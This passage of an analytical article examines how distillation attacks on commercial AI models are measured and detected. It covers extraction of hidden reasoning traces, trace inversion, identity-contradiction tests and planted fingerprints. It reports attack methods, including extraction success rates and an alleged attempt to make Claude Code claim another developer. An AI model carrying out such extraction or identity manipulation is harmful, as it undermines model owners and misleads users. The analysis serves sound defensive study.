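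OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a comparable set of defences. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

This success rate measures how often the attacker gets the training material, whereas a distillation ratio measures the result of training a student on it. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker needs about two attempts per trace at 54.0% and 500 at 0.2%. Even at the lower rate, a big campaign could still collect some traces. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a success rate of 0.2% would yield about 6,000 traces daily, more than the 5,238 prompts in Allouah and colleagues' GSM8K training set.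 This calculation combines one company's test with another's traffic and assumes that the provider doesn't ban the accounts first, so it is only a rough guide to scale.

Withholding reasoning also disadvantages customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the hidden tokens and need them to find out why an automated process went wrong. The teacher's benchmark score wouldn't reflect this disadvantage.

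### Students trained on commercial models' outputs

OpenAI tested whether the full traces are worth protecting. It trained copies of the same starting model on either the teacher's exact reasoning traces or summaries with final answers. According to 新智元, the copies trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. O'Shei reports that they still did better after a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes.

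The distillation effectiveness (DE) of summarising as a defence would be the score of the student trained on summaries divided by the score of the student trained on traces. Finding out whether the first student learned anything from the summaries would require comparing its score with the undistilled student's.

Allouah and colleagues include that score in an experiment with three commercial teachers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the reasoning the services exposed, mainly summaries, and averaged the results over three seeds. The last row comes from the paper's main experiments, where the same student learned from the full, undefended traces of an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

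| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |
| Open 7B model, full traces | 57.2% | 15.2% |

The commercial teachers' scores are not in the accompanying text, but no teacher can score above 100%, so the distillation ratios on GSM8K are at least 52% for Gemini, 54% for Claude and 55% for GPT. If all three teachers solved 95% of the problems, the ratios would be between 54% and 58%.

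The GSM8K gains of more than 50 points probably overstate what the student learned from these teachers, because they are measured from a doubtful baseline of 0.76%. Measured from the 43.5% reported in the paper on conflict-aware adapters, the gains are only 8 to 11 points. The student trained on final answers alone probably did badly because it learned to answer without working through the problem.

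The open 7B model's traces were also about as useful to this student as the commercial models' summaries. On these two benchmarks, an attacker with such a small student would have had little reason to query a commercial service. GSM8K includes worked solutions written by people, so a student trained on those would be a useful control.

On MATH, Gemini's student scored less than one point above the student trained only on answers, and Claude's scored 5 points above it. These gaps may be mostly due to chance, since another of the paper's MATH averages, also over three seeds, had a standard error of 2.9 points.

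The experiment is strong evidence that a commercial model's outputs can still be useful for training when the full trace is hidden. It is weaker evidence about the current campaigns, which mostly aimed at programming, tool use and long tasks. A larger student might also gain much more from a frontier teacher than a 3B student would.

An attacker can also try to fill in the missing reasoning. Allouah and colleagues describe an attack called trace inversion, in which a separate model reconstructs detailed reasoning from a service's summaries and answers, and the student trains on the result. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses this attack. The reconstruction doesn't have to match the hidden original, because any clear and correct reasoning that reaches the answer may teach the student something. A test of summarising as a defence is therefore incomplete if the student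 trains only on the unaltered summaries.

### Why an open model's score divided by a closed model's is not a distillation ratio

Suppose an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, scores 72% on a test and a closed commercial model scores 80%. Dividing the first score by the second gives 90%. This looks like a distillation ratio, and if the open model's developer has been accused of copying the closed model, readers may think it shows how much was copied.

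In a distillation experiment, the researchers know the student's starting point and control its training data. The developer of an open model has its own data, training methods and engineers, so the 90% quotient doesn't show how much the closed model's outputs contributed. Those outputs added 2 points if the open model would have reached 70% without them, but 22 points if it would have reached only 50%.

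The quotient can be high without any copying. Llama2-7B was not distilled from Llama2-70B, yet it averages 82% of the larger model's scores on Huang and colleagues' benchmarks.

The problem is harder with several teachers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list twelve US models from which they say DeepSeek distilled data or abilities. In a hypothetical example, a student scores 60% with no teacher, 70% with either of two teachers alone, and 72% with both. The first teacher adds 10 points on its own but only 2 when the second is also used, because the two teach much the same things. The tester can give the first teacher a single share of the gain only by choosing a rule for dividing the overlap.

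Based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, the agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' AI development. The scale is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but it doesn't show what their models would have scored without it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly points out that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

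The advisory says that DeepSeek used the twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions.

The direct way to measure a teacher's contribution would be to train the accused model again without the teacher's outputs. Only the model's developer has the data to do this, and a second full training run would be very expensive. An outside laboratory could instead train an open model on a similar number of exchanges and report its scores before and after. This would show how much such data can improve one student, but the accused company's model could have gained more or less.

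### Testing whether a model learned from another

Other methods test a finished model for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) look for contradictions in what a model writes about its identity, such as naming another company as its developer, and measure how similar its replies are to those of other models. They found high "distillation degrees" in most of the well-known models they tested, but not in Claude, Gemini or ByteDance's Doubao.

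An identity contradiction suggests that another model's replies were in the training data, but they could have got there by accident. The web contains many chatbot conversations, so a developer that collects web text will pick some up. Lee and colleagues found higher degrees of distillation in base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants. Web text is one possible explanation for this difference, and later training may also hide the signs of distillation.

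A model that gives no contradictory answers about its identity may also have been distilled from another company's model, since its developer can remove that company's name from the data before training. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, Claude Code's replies could have named MiniMax as the developer, and a student model trained on them would pass the identity test.

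Similar replies can also have several causes. One model may have learned from the other, both may have learned from a third, or their developers may have used similar data and rewarded similar answers. If one did learn from the other, an investigator needs other evidence, such as release dates, to tell which was the student. Similarity also doesn't measure how much ability the student gained, as the early imitations of ChatGPT showed.

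An investigator who tests a suspected student through its developer's own service could also unknowingly compare Claude with itself, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. The replies would then match closely even if the suspected student had never trained on Claude's outputs.

Downloading the model and running it locally avoids this problem and gives the investigator the student's exact probabilities. Research presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, examined detection when the student's weights are public but the teacher is available only through an API. The tests used image classifiers and image generators, so they don't show how reliable detection would be for a language model that learned from several teachers and much other data. To judge a match, the investigator also needs comparison models of similar ability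 that did not learn from the suspected teacher.

A fingerprint can provide stronger evidence, because the owner plants it in advance. For example, the owner could train the teacher to give unusual but harmless replies to secret prompts, and later try those prompts on a suspected student. Suppose an unrelated model would give the planted reply to each prompt 5% of the time, and the suspected student gives it for 8 of 20 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the probability of at least 8 matches by chance is about 3 in a million.

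(The "behavioral fingerprinting" in Anthropic's February report is something else. It looks for patterns in the requests that reach Claude, so it can flag a campaign but can't test a finished model.)

A match like this would be convincing evidence that the teacher's outputs reached the student's training data. It wouldn't show how they got there, because the developer could have collected the replies itself, bought them from a reseller or found them on the web. A failed test proves less, since the attacker may never have sent prompts that trigger the planted replies, or may have rewritten the replies before training. Even a perfect match wouldn't show how much the teacher contributed to the student's score, because a model can learn twenty unusual replies without getting better at mathematics or programming.
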